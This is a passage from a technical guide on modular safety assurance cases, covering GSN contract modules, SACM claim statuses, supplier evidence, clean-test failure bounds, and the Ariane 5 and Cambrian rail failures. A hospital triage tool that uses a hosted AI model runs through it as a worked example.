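In Kelly's method, an author could put the undeveloped mark, a diamond, on a goal whose supporting module was not yet known. But the same diamond marked goals that the module's own author still had to finish, so a reader could not tell whether a goal was supported elsewhere or unfinished. The ambiguity remained even after the teams had agreed a contract, because the goal kept its diamond and nothing in the diagram pointed to the contract. The mark did let a team switch to a different supporting module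 without editing the module that needed support.

The group also tried naming the supporting module with a module reference. This made the link visible, but the author of the applications module had to decide in advance which module would provide the support. If that changed, somebody had to edit the applications module too. (The group used this symbol to mean that some goal in the named module would provide support. In the current standard it means that the whole module does.)

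Contracts had their own difficulties. Kelly had proposed recording each one in a table that listed the matched goals, the modules they came from, and the context and evidence that the parties held to be consistent. The group found three faults when it tried to fill in these tables:

- The engineers were unsure what a table was meant to cover, and struggled to fit the necessary information into it.
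- A table had no place for the reasoning that connected one goal to the other, which could be complex and could have assumptions of its own.
- The tables were separate from the GSN diagrams, so a reader of the argument could not see that a contract existed.

The group solved this by writing each contract as a small argument module in GSN. An away goal at the top repeats the claim that needs support, and away goals below it repeat the claims offered as support. The author can add a strategy, a justification and the context from both sides between the top goal and those below it. An author may add support beneath an away goal only in a contract module, and only beneath the goal that needs it.

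Writing the contract in GSN made it part of the argument and provided a place to record the reasoning. A new symbol beneath the goal referred the reader to the contract, and another mark showed that a contract would provide the support but had not yet been written. The diamond could then be reserved for work remaining in the module itself. Because the goal pointed to the contract rather than the supporting module, a team could change the source of support by editing only the contract, which also helps with tracing later changes.

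The trial is better evidence against the old method than for the new one, because Fenn and colleagues were describing their own group's proposal, and the group was still trying out contract modules when they wrote. Other practitioners did accept the idea, since the 2021 GSN standard includes both the contract module and the new mark. The standard keeps the table as an option for simple matches, but recommends a GSN contract when the claim needed and the claim offered do not correspond exactly, which is probably usual with a commercial supplier.

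### A guarantee that covered two partitions

Even with contract modules, comparing contexts remains the hardest part of the work. In the avionics example, the architecture module offered a goal about partitioning, which means keeping applications in separate compartments of the computer so that they cannot interfere with one another. The goal appeared to meet the applications module's need, but a context symbol further down the architecture argument limited the support to partitions p and q.

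An author who read only the public goal would have assumed it covered every partition. If a third application ran in partition r, the architecture module would not have shown that its communications were controlled. Fenn and colleagues therefore require the contract to include any context, assumption or justification lower in the argument that narrows the offered claim. The contract must also include the context that each matched goal inherits from the goals above it.

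Kelly had asked for the collective context of the modules to be consistent, but admitted that this was "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy". For example, one module's evidence might depend on two parts of a system being independent, while another module's model shows a connection between them. Fenn and colleagues add that teams working separately in different fields will almost never write matching contexts. The architecture team may mention operating-system modes that the applications team has never heard of.

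They therefore don't require a match. The claim on offer must satisfy the claim needed in the context that the needed claim inherits, and it must be possible for both claims' contexts to be true at once. The operating-system modes would pass this test if the partitioning worked in every mode the applications might encounter. In an example from SCSC that fails, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but the other module's context limits its support to Monday to Friday. The contract is then invalid, however good the weekday evidence is.

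Neither the trial nor the standard provides a reliable procedure for finding such mismatches. SCSC suggests checklists of known errors, such as different units of measurement. It also warns of subtler cases, for example when the test computer has a different processor speed from the one in service. Fenn and colleagues say context compatibility needs further work.

### Recording the status of a claim

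An away goal repeats the wording of a claim without the argument beneath it, so a reader cannot tell whether the other author has evidence for the claim or merely assumes it. Software can record which is the case alongside the diagram. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets standards for software modelling, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a format for storing and exchanging assurance cases. OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* defines six values for the status of a claim.

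| Status | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The author puts the claim forward, and readers can expect an argument for it | "The tool places urgent referrals high enough for a clinician to reach them in time" |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to provide further argument or evidence | "The tool ranks letters as well in winter as in summer" |
| assumed | The author declares the claim true without supporting it | "The model supplier announces every change of version" |
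| axiomatic | The author declares that the claim is true in itself and needs no argument | "A letter that is first in the queue is ahead of every other letter" |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned the claim | "The hosted model reads letters equally well whoever wrote them", after a test finds more errors in one clinic's letters |
| asCited | The claim takes its status from another claim that it cites | "The lookup's answers match the published list" |

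The first value, "asserted", is the default, so a claim counts as asserted if its author never sets the status, even when nothing supports it. Reviewers should therefore not assume that an asserted claim is supported. OMG's wording allows an asserted claim to belong to an incomplete argument whose support is still to come. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) gives the term a stronger meaning, that evidence supports the claim.

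The last value prevents a claim from gaining credibility when it moves from one case to another. Suppose the hospital copies the lookup operator's claim into its own case and leaves the copy marked as asserted. The operator later discovers that several hundred interactions are missing and marks the original as defeated. The hospital's safety committee reads the hospital's copy, which is still marked as asserted. The hospital never had its own evidence for the claim, so it has no reason to give the claim a better status than the operator does.

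With "asCited", the hospital's claim takes whatever status the operator's claim currently has. OMG makes this transitive, so status passes along a chain of citations. For example, if a cloud company assumes that its data centres fail independently, the model supplier cites that claim, and the hospital cites the supplier's claim, then the hospital's claim is also "assumed". Without this rule, the assumption could appear two documents later as an assertion, although nobody had done any work on it.

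The hospital inherits only the status that the supplier declared for the claim, and a supplier can declare a weak claim as asserted. To judge whether the claim is true, the hospital needs the supplier's evidence. The status also doesn't show whether the claim applies to the hospital's argument. A claim that the supplier fully supports for version 4 will still arrive as "asserted" if the hospital cites it in an argument about version 5.

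OMG is now changing the list. Version 2.3, from October 2023, remains the formal standard, and OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) is a beta of version 2.4, dated September 2026. OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, a list of issues for the revision, gives the reason for the change. A contributor from MITRE, a US research organisation, objected that "defeated" and "asCited" do not belong in the list because they are separate ideas from the other values. For instance, a claim can be both an assumption and defeated, but version 2.3 allows only one value.

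OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, a draft annex to the new version, cuts the list to "axiomatic", "assumed" and "asserted". Defeat and the need for further development become separate properties, and authors can record the need for development on any element. The hospital could then mark "Supplier's evaluation on medical letters" as unfinished until the report arrived, which GSN's hollow diamond does not allow. Authors can also cite a claim outside their own model by its web-style identifier, which suits a supplier's case stored on another company's computers. The annex has no rule for passing status across a citation, so a team that moves to version 2.4 should check whether its software still passes it.

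### A contract for the hosted model

The hospital can now write a contract for its most important dependency. Suppose the model supplier agrees to publish the interface of its safety case but keeps the argument private. The hospital's ranking module contains the goal "The hosted model scores at least 95% of urgent letters as urgent," which only the supplier can help with. The supplier's interface includes the public goal "The model scores at least 97% of urgent letters as urgent."

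SCSC sets out four steps for joining modules. The author matches the goals, checks that their contexts are compatible, confirms that every cited item exists in the other module, and then decides whether the support is sufficient. Matching the goals looks easy here because their wording is almost identical and 97% is higher than 95%. The trouble appears at the second step, when the hospital lists the two contexts side by side.

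| Point of context | Hospital's claim | Supplier's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 4 | Version 4 |
| Form of letter | Typed and scanned | Typed only |
| Patients | All ages | Adults only |
| Meaning of "urgent" | Needs a specialist within two weeks | Needs a specialist within four weeks |
| Source of letters | The hospital's own family doctors | Twelve other hospitals |

The supplier had attached the adults-only restriction to its test set, well below the public goal in the argument, as the avionics team had done with partitions p and q. The hospital sees the restriction only because the interface includes context from the whole argument.

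The two meanings of "urgent" cause the least obvious problem. The supplier's definition is broader, so every letter the hospital calls urgent is also urgent for the supplier, but a good result for the larger group may not hold for the smaller one. Suppose the supplier tested 4,000 urgent letters and the model missed 100, a success rate of 97.5%. If 800 of the 4,000 letters needed a specialist within two weeks, all 100 misses could be among those 800. The model would then have caught 700 of the 800, or 87.5%, which is well below what the hospital needs.

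The supplier can settle this from its existing records. The hospital asks for a recount, and the supplier finds that the model missed 16 of the 800 two-week letters. It publishes a new goal that the model finds at least 96% of such letters, which is below the measured 98% to allow for chance in the sample. Fenn and colleagues describe the same kind of negotiation, in which the person who joins the modules asks a module's owner to make another goal public. Only the owner should be able to make it public.

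Scanned letters and letters about children need a different solution, because the supplier has no results for them. The hospital decides that the tool will send these letters to clinicians unranked, as it already does during an outage, and narrows its claim to typed letters about adults. This repairs the contract, but the tool no longer puts an urgent scanned letter ahead of routine ones, so the hospital needs a new claim that clinicians read unranked letters soon enough.

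The remaining difference is the source of the letters. The supplier cannot show that its test letters resemble those from the hospital's family doctors, because it has never seen the doctors' letters. The hospital therefore adds this claim to the contract as a goal of its own, with a hollow diamond beneath it. The contract mark would be wrong here because no other organisation will compare the letters.

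The finished contract reads as follows.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim needed | "The hosted model scores at least 95% of urgent letters as urgent" (hospital, ranking module) |
| Context of the claim needed | Version 4; typed letters about adults from the hospital's own family doctors; "urgent" means needing a specialist within two weeks |
| Claim offered | "The model scores at least 96% of letters that need a specialist within two weeks as urgent" (supplier, public goal) |
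| Context of the claim offered | Version 4; typed letters about adults from twelve other hospitals |
| Mismatches removed | The supplier recounted its results under the two-week definition. The tool sends scanned letters and letters about children to clinicians unranked |
| Mismatch remaining | The letters come from different places |
| Additional claim | "The supplier's test letters resemble the hospital's own in length, layout and mix of conditions" (hospital, undeveloped) |
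| Justification | Both claims concern the same version, type of letter, age group and definition of urgency, and the supplier's figure exceeds the hospital's. The result therefore carries over if the letters are alike, which the additional claim has to establish |

In the GSN version, the hospital's claim is at the top of the contract module as an away goal. Below it are the supplier's claim, as another away goal, and the additional claim with its diamond. In SACM, the hospital would record the supplier's claim as "asCited" and the additional claim as "needsSupport". In the ranking module, the original goal has only a contract symbol beneath it. If the hospital changes supplier, it can keep that module unchanged and write a new contract, unless it has to narrow the goal again to fit the new supplier's limits.

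A reader can see where this contract is incomplete. A plain away goal would have put "97%" beneath "95%" and left out the children's letters, the scans and the two definitions.

### Difficulties with safety contracts

Such contracts depend on the supplier describing its component properly. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, explain why that is difficult. They use "safety contract" for a description of a component's guaranteed behaviour and the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. They call the link between two modules a "safety argument contract". The hospital's contract is a safety argument contract, but the supplier's half of it, a claim with its context, is a safety contract.

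Their examples come from a fuel gauge for heavy road vehicles, modelled on a real system. They propose remedies for most of the difficulties but did not test them in a certification project.

**Nobody can list every assumption.** Graydon and Bate cite research showing that software developers cannot reliably list everything their software depends on. Formal analysis doesn't solve this, because nobody can prove that a formal model isn't oversimplified. Graydon and Bate therefore reject methods that treat a list of assumptions as complete. A buyer should check the stated assumptions, then search systematically for unstated ones that its own use of the software might violate.

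The hospital's contract could have this problem. The model may read only the first three pages of a letter, and the supplier may have tested it only on letters that short. Neither party would think to write "letters of up to three pages" as context. The hospital would find the limit only by asking what is unusual about its own letters and testing the model on letters with those features, such as one with the urgent paragraph on page five.

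A component's safety depends on the system it runs in, so the safety contract for a general-purpose component is a guess about what buyers will need. For example, the developer of a program that estimates fuel level may not know that it will run in a large vehicle that becomes hard to control without engine power. Graydon and Bate suggest that developers ask likely customers, analyse typical systems, and document any behaviour that could plausibly matter. The buyer must still analyse the hazards of its own system.

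The hospital has partly done this by deriving the claim it needs from its own worry about urgent letters waiting too long. The supplier had never considered a two-week limit and could not reasonably have been expected to.

**Dividing an argument can hide interactions.** A car's speed control and stability control may each have a sound contract and still conflict on a slippery road. Kelly had already answered this objection, arguing that a modular case can include separate modules about how the parts interact, but this works only for interactions somebody has thought of. Kelly also notes that how far authors can argue about parts separately depends on how well the system separates them. The hospital's model and lookup are not well separated, because the model picks out the drug names that the lookup receives. A module about each alone would miss errors that pass between them.

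**Evidence often does not travel with the component.** One part of the fuel gauge converts a sensor reading into a percentage, and its guarantee is an exact formula:

$$f_o = \max\left(0, \min\left(100, \left\lfloor 100 \times \frac{f_i - f_{min}}{f_{max} - f_{min}} \right\rfloor\right)\right)$$

Here f_i is the sensor reading, f_min and f_max are the readings for an empty and a full tank, and f_o is the resulting percentage, rounded down and kept between 0 and 100. If the sensor reads 200 for an empty tank and 1,000 for a full one, a reading of 600 gives 50%. The formula is the same in every vehicle, but when a manufacturer compiles the program for a different processor, the compiler or its settings may introduce a fault, so somebody has to run the tests again.

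Graydon and Bate propose splitting the component's argument to deal with this. One module contains the claims that hold wherever the component is used, such as that the test plan covers every requirement, and an assessor checks it once. The other is a template with gaps where each buyer inserts its own test results. The hospital doesn't compile anything, but it writes its own instructions to the model, and the supplier obtained its results with different instructions. A template would help here too. The supplier could provide the test plan and an argument that it is adequate, and the hospital would run the tests with its own instructions and fill in the results.

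**The same statement can serve different purposes.** A figure for memory use may be a target early in a project, then a rough guide for buyers, and eventually a measured fact. Graydon and Bate add two fields to every contract to distinguish these uses. One gives the confidence that the guarantee deserves, and the other gives its status, such as "design target" or "confirmed". In their example, a limit of 4 kibibytes of program memory has the status "confirmed" but the confidence "informative only", because it comes from a finished product that used one particular processor and compiler. These fields serve a different purpose from SACM's values. The hospital might label the supplier's advertised response time of two seconds "informative only", so that the author of the outage claim knows not to rely on it.

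**There is no good scale for confidence.** Many industries use safety integrity levels, which set how rigorous development must be, but standards define the levels differently, and a level assigned in one industry may mean little in another. Failure rates and Bayesian probabilities look more precise, yet for highly reliable software they generally rest on expert opinion. Another approach is to count how many of the known threats to a claim the developer has dealt with, but this can overstate confidence if there are threats nobody has identified. Graydon and Bate's remedy for this difficulty is their weakest. They suggest a common scale of integrity levels for components, with guidance on how it relates to existing standards, and call for more research.

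Until such a scale exists, the hospital would do better to record facts than a grade in the confidence field of its contract. It could write that the model missed 16 of 800 letters, that the supplier chose the letters and ran the test, and that nobody outside the company has checked the count.

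## Getting evidence from suppliers and passing on their conditions

The hospital's contract for the hosted model relies on the supplier's own count of errors in letters that the supplier chose. A buyer that wants better evidence about a component can ask for the supplier's full safety case or an independent certificate, study records of past use, or run its own tests. It can also design the system so that a failure of the component does no harm. Suppliers often attach application conditions to their evidence. These are restrictions or duties that the safety case places on whoever uses the component. If nobody meets them, the evidence no longer applies.

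### What each route can establish

| Route | What it can establish | Access it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own safety case | The component meets stated claims in the context the supplier assumed | The argument and its evidence, or at least the claims with their full context | The buyer's use differs from the assumed one, or the supplier left out a limit |
| Certificate or safety manual | An assessor checked a named version against a named standard, and the manual explains how to use it safely | The certificate, its scope and the manual | The scope excludes the buyer's version or use, or nobody follows the manual |
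| Service history | Failures were rare in past use | Records of versions, amount of use, conditions and failures | The new use differs, or earlier users missed failures |
| Black-box testing | A limit on the failure rate for inputs like those tested | The ability to run the component and to recognise a wrong answer | The test inputs differ from real ones, or the component changes afterwards |
| Guard or diverse second channel | The system stays safe when the component fails in particular ways | Knowledge of how the component can fail, and control over the design around it | The guard shares a weakness with the component |

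A supplier can write a useful safety case only if it knows what the buyer is worried about. Hawkins and Kelly's *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* addresses large defence projects with many software suppliers. On earlier projects, suppliers had often not understood how their software could contribute to an accident. Some claimed, without enough evidence, to have developed "safe software", and the company assembling the system then had to do expensive extra work.

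Under the framework, the buyer first tells each supplier which hazards its software could contribute to, and how critical each contribution is. The hospital, for example, would tell the model supplier that scoring a probable cancer as routine is far worse than scoring a routine letter as urgent. The supplier could then count the two kinds of error separately.

The framework requires more confidence when more is at stake. At the highest level, the supplier must give "absolute assurance" that the software will always meet its safety requirements. This is probably unattainable, because Hawkins and Kelly list a weakness for every kind of evidence. Tests may not trigger every output, analysis depends on the accuracy of its models, reviews are subjective, and past use may not match the new use. A supplier is more believable if it gives a figure and explains its limits than if it promises certainty.

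A certificate saves the buyer from repeating an assessor's work, but only for the version and use it covers. The buyer also needs the safety manual, since the assessor's conclusion usually assumes that users follow it. A service history with no reported mistakes is useful only if the supplier can say how many letters its customers processed, with which version, and how they would have noticed a mistake.

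### The arithmetic of clean tests

A buyer who can run a component but can't see inside it can still estimate an upper limit on how often it fails. Suppose the hospital gives its tool 300 urgent letters and the tool ranks all of them high enough. The failure rate may still be above zero, since a tool that fails on one urgent letter in 500 would pass this test more than half the time.

If the tool fails on each letter with probability p, and the results are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

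$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 letters the exact answer is 0.99%, so 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This comes from solving Tan's formula for the number of trials for the failure rate instead. A tool with a failure rate above 1% would produce 300 clean trials less than 5% of the time. This does not make it 95% probable that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

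One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. After one failure, the hospital would need about 470 letters in total to bring the bound back to 1%.

These figures hold only under certain assumptions about the sample:

- The test letters are a random sample of the letters that the tool will receive. If the hospital picks tidy ones, the bound applies to tidy letters.
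- The results are independent. If 30 doctors each wrote ten nearly identical letters, the hospital has something closer to 30 trials, and a bound near 10%.
- The hospital recognises every failure. If its reviewers notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%.
- The tool stays the same during the test and afterwards. If the supplier repairs a fault halfway through, the count starts again from zero.
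- The hospital decides the number of letters in advance and reports every result. It cannot discard a failure as untypical and keep the other 299.

The bound also applies only to the mix as a whole. If six of the 300 letters describe one rare cancer, six successes support a bound of just 39% for that cancer. (With so few trials the 3/n approximation is poor, and would give 50%.)

Testing alone cannot show that equipment meets very strict targets. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), cites a European limit of one hazardous random failure in a billion hours for critical signalling equipment. By the same arithmetic, a single unit would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show that it meets this limit. Rail standards therefore also control how suppliers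 develop their software.

### Ariane 5: a good record on a different rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. This component had a good record, and its design was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

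Part of the unit's software aligned it before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had no such need, but its developers kept the function so that the two rockets would have common software.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. During the flight, the software tried to convert a value related to that velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the value was too large. The unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

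The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier built and tested the unit without it.

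Several sources of evidence failed at once. The service history was accurate, but the value could never reach the limit on Ariane 4, so more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem on Ariane 5. The supplier tested the equipment rigorously for environmental conditions but not for the new trajectory. Engineers simulated the whole flight control system with a software model in place of the real unit, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. The backup unit protected the rocket against random hardware faults, but not against a design error in both units.

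A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault. A written limit on the unit's use probably would have too, and Lions and colleagues think such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The engineers knew which variables they had left unprotected, so Graydon and Bate's warning that nobody can list every assumption is less of an excuse here. The engineers could have stated the range of values for which the unit was safe, and the Ariane 5 team could have compared that range with its trajectory.

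### Ye and Kelly's method for off-the-shelf software

Vendors sell commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software ready-made to many customers, who often get little evidence about how it works internally. *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications* (Ye and Kelly, 2004) therefore starts with what the buyer needs, before anyone chooses a product. The paper's example is a prototype program that helps engineers decide whether a military aircraft may fly with a broken part. A commercial database would hold the aircraft's safety data and carry out the risk calculations.

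1. The buyer identifies the hazards of the whole system. Here, the program might show a lower risk than the real one, and an engineer might then clear an unsafe aircraft to fly. Late or missing results do not count as hazards, because engineers can go back to their manual procedures.
2. The buyer lists what the component must do and how each function could fail. The database has to add, edit, retrieve, remove and analyse entries. Ye and Kelly find 15 ways in which these functions could fail, and 13 of them could produce the hazard.
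3. The buyer draws a fault tree, which traces the hazard back to the failures that could cause it. In the example, any one of the 13 database failures would be enough by itself.
4. The buyer grades each failure from 1 to 4, using the severity of the hazard and the amount of protection elsewhere in the system. All 13 receive the highest grade.
5. The buyer writes half of a safety case contract. Each dangerous failure becomes a goal, such as "'fail to retrieve an entry' shall not occur", with a required level of assurance and the context in which it applies.
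6. The buyer examines an actual product and fills in the other half with the claims, assurance levels and context that the available evidence supports. It compares the contexts first, and rejects the product if they conflict too badly.
7. If the two halves match, the buyer records the finished contract. If they do not, it looks for more evidence or adds protection around the component.

The grades in the fourth step come from this table, in which zero protection means that the component's failure alone can cause the hazard.

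| Severity of the hazard | Protection 0 | Protection 1 | Protection 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Critical | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Marginal | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ye and Kelly do not count the engineer's manual check as protection against wrong results, because the manually prepared lists cover only single faults and the program's calculations are hard to repeat by hand. Similarly, the hospital should not count the clinicians' eventual reading of every letter as protection for its ranking claim.

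Ye and Kelly say that the two halves of a contract rarely match. The buyer may be able to get more evidence from vendors, some of whom sell "certification packs", although these often describe the development process. Otherwise, the buyer can trade the breadth of a claim against its strength. For example, the same evidence might weakly support the claim that a failure will never occur, but more strongly support the claim that it will not occur in one particular configuration.

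If the buyer keeps the broad claim, it adds a guard that supports the same goal separately. In the database example, the goal needs level 4 assurance that retrieval will not fail, but the product's evidence reaches only level 2, so the buyer adds a level 4 claim that the system detects and handles every failed retrieval. If the buyer keeps the narrow claim, it needs another claim for the situations left out. Both claims must reach the required level because the goal depends on both.

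This argument relies mostly on the level 4 guard, which the buyer has to build. Building it can still be worthwhile, because a guard is often much simpler than the component it monitors. The right kind of guard depends on the failure.

| Failure of the component | Possible protection |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A check that the answer is reasonable; a simpler in-house monitor whose result the system uses if the two disagree; or three or more independently written versions that vote |
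| Late or missing answer | A watchdog timer, which notices the delay and starts an alternative |
| Corrupted data | A code attached to each record, which no longer matches if the record changes |

Engineers can put several of these into a wrapper, a piece of software between the component and the rest of the system.

The hospital's tool already has a watchdog for outages, and it could also use a guard against interactions that its drug-interaction lookup misses. The hospital's pharmacists could keep their own list of the 200 most dangerous drug pairs, and the tool could check every letter against both the lookup and this list. But if the hosted model picks out the drug names for both checks, neither check will receive a name that the model overlooks. The guard would be better if it searched the text of the letter directly for the names on the pharmacists' list. It would miss unusual spellings,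 but its mistakes would have a different cause from the model's.

### How three industries divide the work

Standards for cars, medical software and railways all let manufacturers use components that somebody else developed. They differ mainly in how much they require from the supplier.

| Standard | What the supplier provides | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, for road vehicles (second edition, 2018) | A component developed for an assumed use, with the assumptions written down | Show that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle, or deal with those that do not |
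| IEC 62304, for medical device software (2006, amended in 2015) | Perhaps only the product and its public documentation | Specify what the software must do, track its version, review its known faults and plan for its failure |
| EN 50129, for rail signalling (2026) | A safety case with application conditions, if the product has one | Fulfil each condition or carry it forward |

ISO 26262 calls a component of this kind a "safety element out of context". The supplier develops it before knowing which vehicle it will go into. Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, say that an argument must connect the assumed context to the real one. Their example is a satellite positioning unit in a car with a motorway autopilot, which drivers may switch on only on certified roads. The unit's supplier can argue that positions are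 accurate to within a certain distance. The car maker must still show that this is accurate enough to distinguish a certified motorway from an ordinary road beside it.

Sljivo (2018), in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, separates contracts that are relevant in every system from those that apply only in particular ones, which helps a car maker see what it can reuse. Sljivo also warns that even when the contracts match, the car maker still needs evidence that the component behaves as its contract describes.

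IEC 62304 covers cases where the supplier offers no safety case. It uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for generally available software that was not developed for a medical device, and for older software without adequate development records. For software whose failure could contribute to an injury, the device manufacturer must specify what the SOUP has to do and what hardware and software it needs to run. The manufacturer must also consider how a SOUP failure could cause harm, and review any list of known faults that the supplier publishes for the version in use.

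EN 50129 has the most explicit rules for passing on conditions. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) is the British version of the current edition, which replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026. National standards bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. Most of the main changes BSI lists concern testing, tools and cybersecurity. The clauses on pre-existing items and on dependencies between safety cases remain.

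The 2018 text, which NEN (2018) published in the Netherlands, requires a safety case to cite the safety case of every system it depends on. The author must show that the new system fulfils each application condition in those cases, or carry the condition forward into the new system's own list. A condition can pass in this way from a product to a type of signalling system, and then to a particular railway line. The people who operate and maintain the line must fulfil any conditions that remain.

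The 2018 edition also covers equipment that was not developed to the standard and performs only part of a safety function. The buyer needs at least a description of what the equipment does, its interfaces, its constraints, its failure rate and its conditions of use. For each dangerous way in which the equipment could fail, the buyer then has three options:

- show that the failure cannot credibly occur
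- provide a complete safety demonstration for the equipment
- detect the failure from outside and put the system into a safe state in time

If the buyer cannot tell which internal parts could cause the danger, it has to use the equipment's full failure rate in its calculations. It also needs a plan for product changes, such as NEN's example of disabling automatic updates. The hospital could not turn these off for its hosted model.

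A later project can rely on an existing independent assessment of a product or a type of system, but not on one of a particular installation. It still has to check that the assessors examined the same version it is using, and the Cambrian project got this check wrong.

### A rail condition from supplier to operator

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales receive their permitted speeds by radio from a control computer. A subsystem called GEST, which the supplier Ansaldo STS had adapted from earlier projects, managed temporary speed restrictions. Each software restart erased these restrictions from the control computer's memory, so GEST had to send them again.

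Speed supervision had to reach safety integrity level 4, the highest, but GEST reached only level 2. The designers made up the difference by requiring signallers to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list after a restart, before they let trains run. This duty is an application condition under EN 50129, because the supplier's safety argument held only if the operator carried it out.

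For the check to work, the supplier also had to ensure that the screen showed what the control computer actually held, and that this information travelled by a different path from the one GEST used to send the restrictions. Otherwise one fault could stop the restrictions and hide their loss. Readers can trace both the duty to check and this requirement on the supplier in RAIB's investigation.

| Stage | What happened | Result |
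|---|---|---|
| Design, by Ansaldo STS | The designers relied on the signallers' check to reach the required integrity | Duty created |
| Requirements, by Ansaldo STS in France | The engineers required the screen to match the control computer, but did not mention a separate data path | Demand lost |
| Software, by Ansaldo STS in Spain | The developers used one part of the program both to send the restrictions and to update the screen | Demand broken |
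| Testing, by Ansaldo STS | The relevant test did not cover a failure of that part | Fault missed |
| Independent assessment, by Lloyd's Register Rail | The assessor asked for proof that someone had independently assessed the original GEST, and accepted a review from a French project | Fault missed |
| Client review, by Network Rail | The operator accepted the safety documents without noticing the missing requirement | Fault missed |
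| Operation, by the signallers | The operating procedure included the comparison with the printed list | Duty passed on and met |

On the night of 19 October 2017, the control computer restarted. The shared part of the GEST software failed, probably because of a corrupted database, and did not send the restrictions. The screen still held data from before the restart, so it marked every restriction as active, and the button for resuming service became available. The signallers could not tell that anything was wrong. Four trains ran without the restrictions the next morning. No accident resulted, but one train passed through a 30 km/h limit near a level crossing at about 80 km/h before its driver reported the fault.

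The French project handled the same condition differently. Its signallers had no GEST screen, so track maintenance staff in another location would have had to do the check. Instead, the engineers changed the control computer to keep temporary restrictions through a restart, so no human check was needed. They made the change after the review that Lloyd's Register Rail had accepted. Ansaldo STS could have made it on the Cambrian lines too, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were already checking the screen. A buyer given a burdensome condition should therefore ask whether the supplier can remove it.

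Service history would have given little warning. The line had used the system since 2011, and by 2017 the control computer was restarting 10 to 12 times a year. Even if GEST had sent the restrictions correctly after each of 70 restarts, the chance of a failure could still have been about 4% per restart by the 3/n rule, or roughly one failure every two years.

The signallers were told to compare the screen with a list. They were not told why the comparison was supposed to work, and could not have checked the reason from the control room. An application condition is more useful if the supplier also records which failure it guards against and what the check itself depends on. With that information, Network Rail could have asked Ansaldo STS to show that the two data paths were separate.

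The hospital can record the model supplier's conditions in the same way. Suppose there are three.

| Supplier's condition | Failure it guards against | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Send only typed letters about adults | The model scores a kind of letter that nobody has tested | Met: the tool filters letters by file type and by the date of birth in the hospital's own records |
| Never treat a missing score as "not urgent" | An outage pushes urgent letters down the queue | Met: the tool sends these letters to a clinician unranked |
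| A clinician reads every letter | The model gives an urgent letter a low score | Carried forward to the outpatient department, which must provide enough clinicians |

The last condition works only if clinicians read the letter itself. If the hospital later shows them a summary from the same model to save time, they will be checking the model's score against its own summary. The model could give a low score because it missed a sentence that its summary also leaves out, and the clinician would have no more warning than the signallers had.

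## Outside AI models, datasets and hosted services

The hospital's tests of the hosted model and the supplier's conditions for using it both refer to version 4. The hospital cannot read the version number off the model, as an engineer can with a signalling computer. It only sends a model name with each letter, and the supplier decides which software handles the request. A licensed dataset does not change after purchase, but its faults are hard to see because a wrong grade looks just like a right one.

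| Outside item | Claim it usually supports | What the user cannot see | Evidence the user can get | What would close the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model does the task accurately enough on the user's own inputs | Training data, filters, routing, and when any of these change | The user's own tests, the supplier's reports, regular checks for change | Good results on the user's inputs, and proof that the tested configuration is the one in service |
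| Dataset | A test result is a fair guide to performance in use | How people chose and labelled the examples, and who else has trained a model on them | The file, its documentation, a sample relabelled by the user's experts | Records of origin and labelling, a match with the intended population, and enough relabelled examples for the claim |
| Other hosted service | Answers match a stated source, and failures are recognisable | The data behind today's answers | Queries with known answers, outage records, the operator's safety case | A dated copy of the data that the user can test and keep |

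### What a test result belongs to

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* defines the system under assessment as the whole deployment, including the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment. Changing any of these may change what the system does. The temperature setting, for example, controls how much randomness goes into each answer. Setting it to zero makes answers more repeatable while the model stays the same, but doesn't prevent the supplier from replacing the model.

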